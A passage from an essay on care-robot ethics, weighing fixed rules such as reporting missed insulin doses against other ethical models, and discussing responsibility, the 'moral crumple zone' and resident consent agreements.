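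The best reply is to keep the principle for the people who write the rules. They can discuss what harm means in a particular home, with particular medicines, and give the robot a rule it can check, such as "report a missed insulin dose within ten minutes". Hutler and colleagues are more ambitious, and some of them are developing software that recognises objects and people in a scene and links an object's dangers to a particular person's vulnerabilities. This suits physical hazards, such as a small object near a young child, much better than an argument about a tablet.

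The objection is more serious for the alternatives than for specific rules. The character model needs a number for wellbeing, and the Andersons' principle needs a degree of harm for each action. Both require a definition of harm before the robot can decide what to do, whereas the insulin rule works without a general definition. Hutler and colleagues generally support the Andersons' approach but also worry that examples written for human carers could teach robots the wrong lesson. For instance, it may be right for a health worker to challenge a patient whose decision isn't fully autonomous, but people may not want a robot to make that judgment.

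### Who answers for a breach

The last objection is that a robot can't have duties. For Andtfolk and Estman, responsibility in care includes being able to answer for what one has done to the person who suffers. Robots carry out programmed functions and can't answer for anything. On this view, a robot that fails to report a missed dose has malfunctioned, and calling the failure a breach of duty hides who should explain it.

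Software can still use the language of obligation. Calling the robot the addressee of a rule specifies what it should do, and a log can record a "breach" without blaming the machine. Andtfolk and Estman themselves leave responsibility with caregivers, designers and institutions. But Kimani points out that when responsibility is spread over so many people, it can belong to no one in particular. It may also fall on whoever was closest. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

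Responsibility therefore has to rest with named people. Each rule should have an owner who approved it and can change it, and somebody should be responsible for acting on the robot's reports. Fixed rules make this fairly easy. If the robot stays silent about insulin because obedience ranks above reporting, the home can find the person who chose that order. In the character model, the same silence could result from the autonomy formula, the practitioner's opinion, the choice of similar cases or the manager's settings, and the people responsible for each could reasonably say that their own part was sensible. The Andersons' principles are in between. The home can trace each clause to the cases behind it and the ethicists who judged them, but somebody else may have set the scores for the resident's situation.

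### Handing the case to a person

Having the robot call a person partly answers most of these objections. A person can recognise a situation that nobody foresaw, ask about the resident's reasons, weigh different harms and take responsibility for the decision. Hutler and colleagues also think robots should leave ethically complex tasks to trained professionals.

The resident who missed a dose, however, asked the robot not to tell anyone, and the robot can't ask a nurse whether to report the dose without in effect reporting it. A general rule to hand over difficult cases would therefore decide every such conflict against the resident, even though it would appear to leave the decision to someone else.

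It is better for the resident and their doctor to agree before the first reminder on which missed doses the robot will report, to whom and how quickly. If the resident later asks the robot not to report a missed dose of a medicine on that list, the robot can remind them of the agreement and report it. If the medicine isn't on the list, the robot doesn't report the missed dose, but tells the resident what its log contains. This is again a fixed rule, but the resident has consented to it.

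The agreement won't cover everything. The resident may change their mind, and a person with dementia may not remember agreeing. The robot still needs someone to call in those cases. That person should get the name of the medicine, the number of missed doses and the resident's own words, and should have the time and authority to visit. Without these, the nurse becomes the crumple zone that Kimani describes, responsible for a decision with no real chance to make it well.
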